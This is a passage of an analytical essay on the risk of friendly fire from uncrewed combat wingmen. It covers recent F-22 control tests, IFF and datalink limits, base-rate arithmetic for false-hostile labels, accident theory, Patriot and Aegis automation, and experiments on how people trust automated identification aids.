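Before its uncrewed wingmen were ready, the United States practised with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone. The Air Force expects the F-22 to be the first fighter to command them. In 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 through a mock combat mission, according to The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot also had to manage the drone, using a tablet. In a second test, an F-22 pilot changed the MQ-20's route, had it fly a combat air patrol and ordered simulated attacks on threats, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

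Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' FQ-42A were both flying alongside crewed fighters by September 2026. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teaming. A week later, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that teaming trials were "on the horizon" for the wingmen. The accompanying picture is labelled as showing the YFQ-42 in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E.

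A fighter pilot first gave an order from the cockpit to one of the new wingmen in early October (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot, flying an F-22, served as an airborne "quarterback" and gave a YFQ-44A "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). According to a Taiwanese news report (曾, 2026, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*), the pilot commanded a single drone, whose software interpreted the orders and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The F-35 pilots in the earlier formation flight had given no such orders.

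High-level orders differ in how much they leave to the software. If the pilot points to a track and orders an attack, the pilot has picked the target. If the pilot orders the wingman to protect an area of airspace, the software must work out which aircraft there are threats, even if it then requests permission to fire. The public descriptions of the October flight do not make clear which kind of order the pilot gave, or whether the simulated tasks included any friendly or neutral aircraft.

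*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's software flew several wingmen in formation in November, using tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. A wingman fighting at that range depends on IFF, datalinks, its sensors and reports from others.

In an earlier exercise, in April 2026, the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group in Nevada that is preparing the wingmen for service, flew the YFQ-44A without Anduril staff in charge. Its commander, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*, said that every sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" at the controls. Having operators fly the aircraft early is worthwhile, as the Army's experience with Patriot crews showed. But the exercise's published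 aims were about preparing and flying the aircraft, which is a different skill from noticing that a hostile label is wrong.

### IFF, datalinks and lost contact

The Air Force's July release does not mention IFF, but this does not mean the wingmen lack it. The Air Force had little reason to list transponders in a press release about a missile, and it may prefer not to disclose such details.

*USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that online flight trackers spotted four of the wingmen leaving Nevada in December 2026 and followed them to Florida. Such websites rely mainly on signals from aircraft transponders, so the drones were probably transmitting the kind that civil air traffic control uses, which would help controllers keep airliners away from them. The flight does not establish that the drones can answer in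 Mode 5.

A little more is public about datalinks. Before the July firing, testers checked the link between the YFQ-44A and its missile in a simulated environment. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that General Atomics highlighted the role of communications technology owned by the US government in the F-22's 2025 flight with the MQ-20. Shared technology could make it easier to connect aircraft from different makers. But a connection is not enough, as the Mode 5 trials of 2013 showed. A link can carry an operator's orders to a wingman without carrying the identities of other aircraft nearby.

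Losing contact with a wingman raises a harder problem. *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (Penney, 2022), a paper for the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, argued that wingmen must be able to continue their missions if an enemy cuts their datalinks. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ in 2024 that the company's technology lets aircraft do this with "no remote pilot, no communications, and no GPS". Penney was stating a need and Tseng was describing his company's product, so neither statement establishes what the Air Force's wingmen are programmed to do.

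This ambition is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's promise about weapons. If a person must approve each shot, a wingman that loses contact can keep flying, watch or head home, but it cannot begin a new attack, so an enemy can effectively disarm it by jamming the link. The Air Force could avoid this by letting operators approve attacks in advance, but then nobody could withdraw the approval if a friendly aircraft appeared while the link was down. The July release does not address that choice, or what happens to an attack ordered a few seconds before the link fails. It says the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", which no radio link can guarantee in a war.

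If a wingman's position reports travel over the same link as its orders, a break in that link could also endanger the wingman itself, as one account of the S-70's loss suggests.

### Emerald Flag

On 3 December 2026 the Air Force confirmed that the four wingmen, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s, had left for Emerald Flag, a US exercise focused on the networks that link different forces. The 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has led the exercise since 2020. The wingmen landed at Tyndall Air Force Base, near Eglin, after a trip of roughly 1,785 miles. As of 6 December, only their arrival in Florida is confirmed, and no account of what they did in the exercise appears to have been published.

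In September Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said the planned exercise would be the wingmen's first large one and the first live demonstration of their "end-to-end chain". They would join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive against enemy air power. Bartlett expected the wingmen's part to be small and wanted pilots to build trust in them. Some of the questions were basic, such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

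If Emerald Flag went as Bartlett described, it put these wingmen in the same fight as several kinds of friendly aircraft, a much more relevant setting than the missile firings. The organisers of an exercise know where every friendly aircraft was, so unlike accident investigators they could calculate a false-hostile rate. The published aims do not include calculating one, and they do not specify whether anyone would deliberately switch off a transponder or jam a datalink.

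Earlier in the year, the MQ-28 had flown with a US F-15EX fighter in Valiant Shield 26, a large exercise in the Pacific. The Experimental Operations Unit was involved.

### Collisions between teammates

A wingman can also destroy a friendly aircraft by flying into it. In spring 2025 the US Marine Corps was experimenting with teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, using Kratos's XQ-58A Valkyrie drone. Colonel Derek Brannon, whose group plans the future of Marine Corps aviation, said the Marines still had a lot to learn about "executing next to an F-35, and not hitting each other", according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*.

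Collision is a separate hazard from friendly fire, because two aircraft can identify each other correctly and still collide. An IFF reply establishes that an aircraft is friendly, but avoiding a collision requires knowing exactly where it is and where it will be in a few seconds. Automatic systems for avoiding other aircraft have existed for decades, but TWZ notes that their makers designed them largely for orderly, controlled airspace.

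TWZ also pointed to a weakness in a test of the X-62A, a modified F-16 flown by AI. The Air Force announced in 2024 that the X-62A had fought a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, but it later emerged that the two aircraft were sending each other data throughout. The X-62A therefore had data that it would not get from an enemy, or from a friendly aircraft with a broken datalink.

There has been progress on both problems since. Wingmen have flown in formation with F-35s and with one another, and Rogoway's article links to a TWZ report that the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet playing an enemy. An infrared sensor detects heat, so it works without the other aircraft's cooperation. But formation flying is more predictable than a fight, in which a crewed fighter may turn hard without warning its wingman. Finding the T-38 was also a separate task from deciding whose side it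 was on, which the testers had already settled by assigning it the enemy role.

### Do wingmen give people more time?

The Air Force says wingmen will extend the reach of crewed aircraft and the awareness of their crews. Penney adds that they could free people to concentrate on unforeseen events and managing the battle. If both are right, wingmen might reduce friendly fire by giving pilots better information and more time to consider it.

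A wingman flying ahead of a fighter could give the pilot more time to identify an unknown aircraft. Suppose the wingman is 60 kilometres ahead, its sensors have the same range as the fighter's, and the unknown aircraft approaches head-on. If the fighter and the unknown aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second, the pilot learns of it 100 seconds sooner than from the fighter's own sensors. By the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute in total.

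An uncrewed wingman could also fly closer to inspect an unknown aircraft while everyone holds fire. The lead F-15 pilot over Iraq in 1994 avoided getting closer partly for fear of ground fire, but Penney argues that commanders can accept heavier losses of uncrewed aircraft. Close inspection seems to me the most promising way for wingmen to prevent friendly fire.

The published tests do not yet show that a wingman can identify aircraft with its own sensors. Both American missile firings tested the wingman as a shooter against a simulated target, so its sensors had no aircraft to find or examine.

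A pilot with several wingmen would also have to divide the extra time among them. Penney cites industry studies in which each crewed aircraft leads six or seven wingmen. If six wingmen each proposed a target during those 100 seconds, the pilot would have less than 17 seconds for each, while also flying a fighter. In the October test, the F-22 pilot managed one wingman. Trevithick and Altman list workload among the problems the Air Force still has to solve, and link to a general's warning that data could overwhelm pilots when they control these aircraft.

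More sensors help most when they provide independent evidence. If a wingman's infrared sensor shows that a supposed missile has the shape of a fighter, the pilot has a reason to stop. If the wingman only repeats the label "hostile" that it received over the datalink, the pilot sees what look like two sources agreeing when there is only one, much as the Patriot operators did before they shot down Nathan White.

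## What probability and accident theory predict

None of these systems has a published false-hostile rate, but we can calculate how low the rate would have to be before a crew could trust the label "hostile". That limit depends mainly on how many of the aircraft around the crew are friends.

### Rare enemies and false alarms

The Defense Science Board counted roughly 4,000 coalition sorties for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged during the 2003 Iraq war. Suppose an identification process encounters friends and enemies in that ratio and correctly labels 990 of every 1,000 enemies hostile. It would also examine 4 million friends for every 1,000 enemies, so even a very low error rate among friends would produce many wrong labels.

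| False-hostile rate | Friends labelled hostile | Enemies labelled hostile | Share of hostile labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 990 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 990 | 4% |
| 1 in 400,000 | 10 | 990 | 1% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. In the first row, the process correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friends and 99 percent of enemies, but four out of five of its hostile labels are wrong. If friends and enemies were equally common, only one in a thousand of its hostile labels would be wrong.

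In general, with R friends per enemy, a false-hostile rate f and a detection rate d, the share of hostile labels that are wrong is Rf / (Rf + d). Better detection barely changes this share. Detecting every enemy instead of 99 percent of them would lower the 29 percent figure by about a fifth of a percentage point. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate also limits the performance of software that watches computer networks for intruders. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it detects is.

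People could also defend Patriot's record this way, even though 18 percent of its engagements hit friends. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, Green, an officer who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown more than 15,800 sorties and said Patriot had left 99.8 percent of them alone. (Hitting two in 15,800 actually means sparing 99.99 percent.) When friendly aircraft are this common, a weapon can spare nearly all of them and they can still make up a large share of what it hits.

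The 4,000-to-1 ratio counts sorties, which are not independent observations. Some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery, and others passed several. An aircraft with a dead transponder won't answer any battery on its way home. If the false-hostile rate stays the same, this clustering doesn't change the average shares in the table, but it makes errors arrive in bursts with long quiet periods between them.

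The ratio of friends to enemies also varies from hour to hour, so a crew needs to know who is flying near them now. With only ten friends per enemy, a false-hostile rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about 1 percent of hostile labels wrong. In 2024, the Gettysburg's crew believed that no friendly aircraft were in the air, which would have meant that no hostile label could be wrong.

### How certain a crew should be before firing

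A defender could cut the false-hostile rate to zero by never labelling anything hostile, but would then let every attacker through. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 American sailors. A year later the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts both incidents in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Excessive caution also does less visible harm. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Who Goes There* that fear of friendly fire has constrained tactics and manoeuvre.

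If F is the harm of shooting down a friend and M is the harm of letting an attacker through, firing does less harm on average than holding fire when the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds F / (F + M).

With a false-hostile rate of 1 in 10,000, a hostile label is right about 71 percent of the time. If the defenders of an aircraft carrier consider failing to fire at an attacker ten times as bad as killing a friend, they should fire whenever the probability that the target is hostile exceeds 9 percent, so this label is enough. Fighters defending a wide area, who consider killing a friend ten times as bad, need 91 percent and should hold fire. With a false-hostile rate of 1 in 1,000, a hostile label is right only 20 percent of the time. By their own valuation, the carrier's defenders should still fire, even though they would mostly be shooting at friends.

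The calculation assumes that the crew knows these probabilities, which no real crew does, and that it must decide immediately, though often it could wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for further signals before responding to an alarm, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The 60-second delay in the 1995 Patriot simulation worked similarly. Waiting helps only if there is time and the next signal provides new information.

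Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, a crew needs better evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to add a second check.

### Two checks that fail together

Suppose a battery treats a track as hostile only when two checks both label it hostile, and each check alone wrongly labels one friend in 1,000 hostile. If the checks fail independently, both will be wrong about one friend in a million. With 4,000 friends per enemy, only about 0.4 percent of hostile labels would then be wrong. The battery would be slightly more likely to miss an attacker, because both checks must detect it. If each check detects 99 percent of enemies, both will detect about 98 percent.

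But multiplying the two error rates is valid only if the second check is no more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong. Suppose instead that the second check also misidentifies half of the friends that the first misidentifies, because the same things often mislead both. Both then fail for one friend in 2,000, which is half the error rate of the first check alone, and about 67 percent of hostile labels are wrong.

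*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says that "three separate, independent systems failed" in the Tornado shootdown: the software's classification, the IFF and the human operator. The failures were not independent, because the dead transponder contributed to the software's wrong label and the crew relied on that label.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had backup generators in case it lost power and 30-foot walls in case of flooding. In 2011 an earthquake cut the power and also caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

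Identical software can have the same effect. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Having several F-22s gave no protection because they all shared the fault. According to *Army of None*, they got back by following their tanker aircraft, which relied on an older computer system and did not share the fault.

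If six uncrewed wingmen run the same mission autonomy software, their agreement that a track is hostile may provide little more evidence than one aircraft's judgment. A shared air picture can cause the same problem among units with completely different software if they all copy one wrong identity from the datalink. The US Air Force's policy of using several software suppliers could reduce the risk from shared software, but it would not reduce the risk from a shared air picture.

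### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene.

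Perrow wrote partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the stuck one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had predicted the combination.

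The F/A-18 shootdown fits this pattern well if Hawley is right that a false track, the standby rule and the automatic mode combined to turn a routine order into a launch. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because tests had already shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow distinguished normal accidents from disasters caused by serious managerial failures, which were not inevitable. Scharre counts both Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents and argues that their different causes suggest more hidden faults. That is plausible, but a known fault that nobody fixed is poor evidence that accidents are unavoidable. The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown fits Perrow's model even less, because the F-15 pilots had plenty of time.

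Perrow's theory also implies that an obvious remedy can backfire, because centralising a system makes it less complex but more tightly coupled, and decentralising it does the reverse (*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, 2021). If every wingman takes identities from one central air picture, crews have a single source to check, but an error in that picture reaches every shooter at once. Letting each wingman identify aircraft for itself may keep errors local, but pilots must then deal with conflicting labels.

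The main weakness of Perrow's theory is that it predicts an accident will eventually happen but does not give a rate. Almost any record of safe operation is consistent with that prediction, because the accident may not have happened yet. An air force needs to know whether to expect a shootdown every 20,000 sorties or every 20 million.

### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of US aircraft carriers. They found that these high-reliability organisations train people thoroughly, worry constantly about failure and learn from near misses. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organisation.

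The strongest military example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It started SUBSAFE after losing USS Thresher in 1963, and inspectors have since checked every safety-critical component against its specification throughout a submarine's life. When Scharre published *Army of None* in 2018, the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. But identification is harder to certify than a component, because a label that is right one day can be wrong the next.

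The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected high-reliability theory to explain why none had detonated by accident. Instead he found a "long series of close calls" and reluctantly sided with Perrow. The record does not settle the argument, because a defender of high-reliability theory could reply that the safeguards worked each time.

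*Machine Failing* (2024) criticises both schools for neglecting how militaries buy software, often from contractors and with little input from its users. The causes of an accident can therefore predate the battle by decades, and Hawley's history of Patriot supports this.

#### Patriot and Aegis

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that both Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person triggering each shot. Scharre argues that the difference between them was how people used the automation. He watched a crew run simulated engagements at the Aegis training centre in Virginia.

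Patriot crews in 2003 chose from a handful of modes whose rules the designers had written years before. On an Aegis ship, officers and senior sailors start writing the rules, called doctrine, months before they deploy. They can require a person to approve shots at aircraft while letting the system fire by itself at cruise missiles, which leave less time to decide. They keep separate rules for saturation attacks, in which so many missiles arrive that people can't keep up. Only the captain can activate the weapons doctrine or authorise someone else to do so. When the ship arrives in a new region, the crew tests the doctrine with the weapons physically disconnected, to see whether anything in the local environment would make the system fire.

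In Auto-Special, the most automated setting, Aegis fires without further approval, but the crew Scharre watched still kept a hand on a key that cuts power to the weapons, and turned it back to safe as soon as the missile had launched. Their instructor, Captain Pete Galluch, had 18 years' experience when he took command of his own ship, while the Patriot officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews also get steady feedback from using their system at sea every day, while Patriot crews practise in a "sham environment".

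Scharre wrote in 2018 that there had been no similar accident with Aegis since the Vincennes, but the Gettysburg had one in 2024. A defender of the high-reliability view could answer that the Gettysburg's strike group had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation, because it had trained together too little and tolerated known faults for weeks. That seems true, but if people identify a high-reliability organisation by its lack of accidents, and stop calling it one after an accident, a commander cannot use the theory to tell in advance which ships are safe.

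A better test would examine what an organisation checks before anything goes wrong. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) report in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* that the Army still judges the readiness of Patriot units only by maintenance and equipment replacement. They add that commanders cannot gauge how much risk they accept when they use uncrewed wingmen, and propose rating the data behind the aircraft's software on seven criteria, including its security and how well people understand it.

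### How autonomy could make a failure worse

Scharre argues that an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets by itself, could do more damage than a person before anyone stopped it. He accepts that it might make mistakes less often.

Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a friendly radar, but it could still destroy only one. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out, and others with the same software might do the same elsewhere. Scharre calls this mass fratricide. He thinks it extremely unlikely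 that thousands of people would make the same mistake at once.

In Scharre's view, a person who must approve each shot works like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. The first mistake may still happen, but the person can prevent the second. This assumes that someone notices the mistake in time. In 2003, officers who saw 15 false missiles on their screen held fire, but they had learned to distrust the screen only after the F/A-18 shootdown. In Kuwait in 2026, if press reports are right, one pilot shot down three friendly jets with three separate missiles. Scharre's point about human variety also assumes that people judge for themselves. Patriot crews shared the same drills and the same trust in the software, so they varied less than he supposes.

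How much of Scharre's argument applies to uncrewed wingmen depends on which of his three possible rules they follow after losing contact. Under "fail-safe", the aircraft attacks only targets that a person has already authorised. Under "fail-dangerous", it may also shoot back in self-defence. Under "fail-deadly", it may attack new targets without approval. The US Air Force's promise that its wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons" is compatible only with "fail-safe".

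### The case that automation reduces friendly fire

The Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner is the best historical argument for more automation. The crew was fighting Iranian boats when the airliner and an Iranian F-14 took off from the same airport in quick succession, and the crew confused the two tracks. The airliner was answering IFF and following a commercial route. Scharre thinks an Aegis system running well-written doctrine would not have fired, because software would not have lost track of those facts in the middle of a gun battle. Software also doesn't tire during a long watch. But this argument assumes that the software receives correct data. On the Gettysburg the IFF display was faulty, and a computer relying on the same data would have been wrong too.

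Automation can also serve only to prevent shots. The US Army's C-RAM system defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, often at airfields with friendly aircraft overhead. It automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, and a person still verifies every target. A mistake in this safeguard is more likely to let a shell through than to kill a pilot. But it protects only aircraft that the system has already identified as friendly, so a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed might get no sector.

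William Kennedy, who worked on reactor safety for 25 years, told Scharre that automation may be more reliable than people in emergencies that designers can study in advance, but that people are needed for the ones designers didn't foresee. If so, the best division of work between people and machines depends on how much friendly fire is predictable. Much of it is, since dead transponders and missing codes recur from war to war. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that militaries should pay less attention to how reliable an AI model is by itself and more to how well it fits the team around it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* warns that new systems can reduce human error while adding new kinds of their own, so counting only the old errors would make these systems look safer than they are.

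CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* goes further and finds that the problems people commonly fear from autonomy pose little real risk of friendly fire. It argues that militaries use weapons within a larger process for deciding on force, which many critics ignore. This is a fair objection to arguments that treat a drone as acting alone. But it depends on the larger process working, and much of the failure in 2003 and 2024 was in that process.

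Uncrewed aircraft could carry more sensors, which help only if they provide independent evidence, and could also make it easier to hold fire. A pilot who believes a missile battery is about to fire has a strong reason to shoot first, as the F-16 pilot did near Najaf. Under Scharre's fail-safe rule, an uncrewed aircraft that lost contact could jam an attacker but not shoot back. Commanders could order the same restraint at other times because nobody aboard would die. This assumes that they are willing to lose the aircraft and that only the aircraft is in danger. If it is protecting a crewed fighter or a ship, holding fire puts lives at risk.

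## Experiments on people who use automated identification aids

If a person must approve every shot, a machine's wrong label leads to friendly fire only when that person accepts it. Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can measure how often people accept wrong labels, because they know which targets were friends. Most participants have been volunteers at a computer, working with an aid that is sometimes wrong.

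### An aid that recognises only friends

Canada's defence research agency ran a series of such experiments in the 2000s. Several simulated an infantry version of IFF, which Bryant (2009) describes in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The rifle carries a laser interrogator, and each friendly soldier's helmet carries a transponder. Like aircraft IFF, the device can identify only friends, so a target that does not reply remains unknown.

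Even people who know how reliable such an aid is can easily misread an "unknown" answer. Suppose the aid recognises 80 percent of friends and never mistakes an enemy for one. With 50 enemies and 50 friends, 60 targets will not reply, and 50 of those (83 percent) will be enemies. With 10 enemies and 100 friends, 30 targets will not reply, and 10 of those (33 percent) will be enemies. A soldier who hears "80 percent reliable" and concludes that an unanswered target is 80 percent likely to be an enemy will be about right in the first case and badly wrong in the second, although the aid works equally well in both.

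Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people rely on such an aid sensibly, and whether telling them its reliability helps. They recorded how often each participant shot enemies and how often each shot friends. Counting how often participants agreed with the aid would not have been enough, since they might have reached the same answer by eye. From the shooting rates, the researchers calculated how well each person could tell enemies from friends and how readily that person fired. Because they had set the share of enemies and the payoff for each outcome, they could also calculate how readily an ideal participant would fire. They compared this with how readily each participant fired to determine whether that person was relying on the aid too much or too little.

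Participants had trouble estimating the aid's reliability for themselves. Those who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but participants' trust did not match its accuracy well. When the experimenters disclosed the true reliability, participants relied on the aid appropriately. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not the error rates.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a graphic visibly degraded as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the identification instead of showing the two separately. For a fighter pilot, this would favour a "hostile" symbol that degrades as reliability falls over a percentage shown elsewhere on the screen, although the participants in these experiments were not flying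 aircraft.

### When a warning does not help

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes a later Canadian experiment in which 24 people played an infantry soldier in a first-person game and had to shoot only the enemies. They played with no aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF light, and with a handheld map of friendly positions. Both aids significantly reduced shots at friends, and neither was better than the other. However, participants became more willing to fire when they had the map.

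In a second experiment, with another group of 24, the researchers made the map lag ten seconds behind the friends' real movements. Participants shot significantly more friends, whether or not the researchers had warned them about the lag. In both conditions they were strongly inclined to fire, although the sensible response to a late map is to fire less readily.

This does not contradict the earlier result, because the two warnings gave people different information. Someone who knows that a fifth of friends won't reply can adjust how much weight to give to silence, but knowing that the map is ten seconds late doesn't show where the friends are now. The same delay would matter much more in the air, where a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds. Its symbol would be in the wrong place unless the software projected its position forward.

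Telling people about an aid's bias can also make them more likely to repeat its mistakes. Hollands studied an automatic target detector that favoured one kind of answer, and described the results to Motherboard for its article *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*. Participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever answer it favoured.

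Few of these experiments used real weapons, but in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds from rifles fitted with an identification aid while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight. The aid was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. As the researchers had expected, both the aid's reliability and the goggles had significant effects.

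#### Expecting an enemy

The Canadian programme also tested how expecting a threat affects identification. Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin had 28 army reservists patrol a simulated village and decide whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some rounds, the reservists read that there was a general threat in the area. In those rounds they reported more enemies, but they were not significantly better at spotting the real ones, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies. The last effect was only marginal, so this experiment alone is weak evidence. It is consistent with the Gettysburg shootdown, in which a crew expecting cruise missiles mistook two jets for missiles.

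Bryant and Smith found a stronger effect when friends might carry something conspicuous that normally marked an enemy. Participants then tended to shoot more friends. The Black Hawks that F-15 pilots shot down in 1994 had fuel tanks where enemy helicopters carried weapons.

### Cadets and aircraft

The most relevant recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

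The researchers' main comparison used only the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the trials counted, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because they include trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the chance of a switch was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

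Even these figures don't measure how often a machine's error would go uncorrected. There were only two possible answers, so a cadet whose first answer was wrong already agreed with a wrong AI and had no reason to switch. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did as well in the timed trials, then when the AI was wrong, about 23 percent of them would have started with its answer and roughly another 8 percent would have switched to it, leaving the error uncorrected about 30 percent of the time. This rough estimate is probably low, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

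Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than misplaced trust. That figure is probably far too high. They say the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if it included every easy trial with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy trials each, AI advice in four out of nine). In many of those trials the participant had presumably already chosen the right answer, so there was no contrary advice to reject.

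The researchers suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may explain why they did better, but accept that they cannot prove this from the experiment. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and public experience of AI changed a great deal in between.

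The cadets were also about twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent for one still in testing). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets trusted a claim about testing that they could not check, as does a pilot who trusts the air force's word that the software has passed its tests.

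### Supervising several uncrewed aircraft

The experiment in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) most closely resembled the job of a pilot with wingmen. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four collaborative combat aircraft from a tablet. In each of four missions, they had to attack the real air defence emitters among five objects and ignore the decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each object. Under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. The scores were sometimes misleading, but participants could check them against each drone's own readings.

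When the scores were misleading, participants followed them less often, but this did not fully make up for the bad scores, and they classified significantly fewer objects correctly. Their trust, which they rated from 1 to 5 during the mission, averaged 3.82 in missions that began with good scores and 2.37 in those that began with bad ones.

In one mission the first three scores were good and the last two bad, but trust did not fall significantly when the accuracy changed. (The paper's text and its design table disagree about which mission this was, but the trust ratings fit the text.) A pilot may therefore keep trusting a system that fails halfway through a flight. However, trust reset with each mission, perhaps because participants had learned that the system was unpredictable.

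The experimenters also tried to add workload by making some fishing boats hostile, so that participants had to steer around them. In one mission, the people who reported a heavier workload classified fewer objects correctly. The other missions showed no such link, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that the boats were not demanding enough. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many wingmen a pilot can supervise before errors go unnoticed. Both researchers work for CAE, a simulation and training company that paid for the study.

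#### Do explanations help?

A pilot might catch more errors if the software explained its advice. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested this with students who choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from a program that is usually right. Like a pilot approving a shot, the students must decide whether to accept a machine's proposal, although their task doesn't involve identifying anyone.

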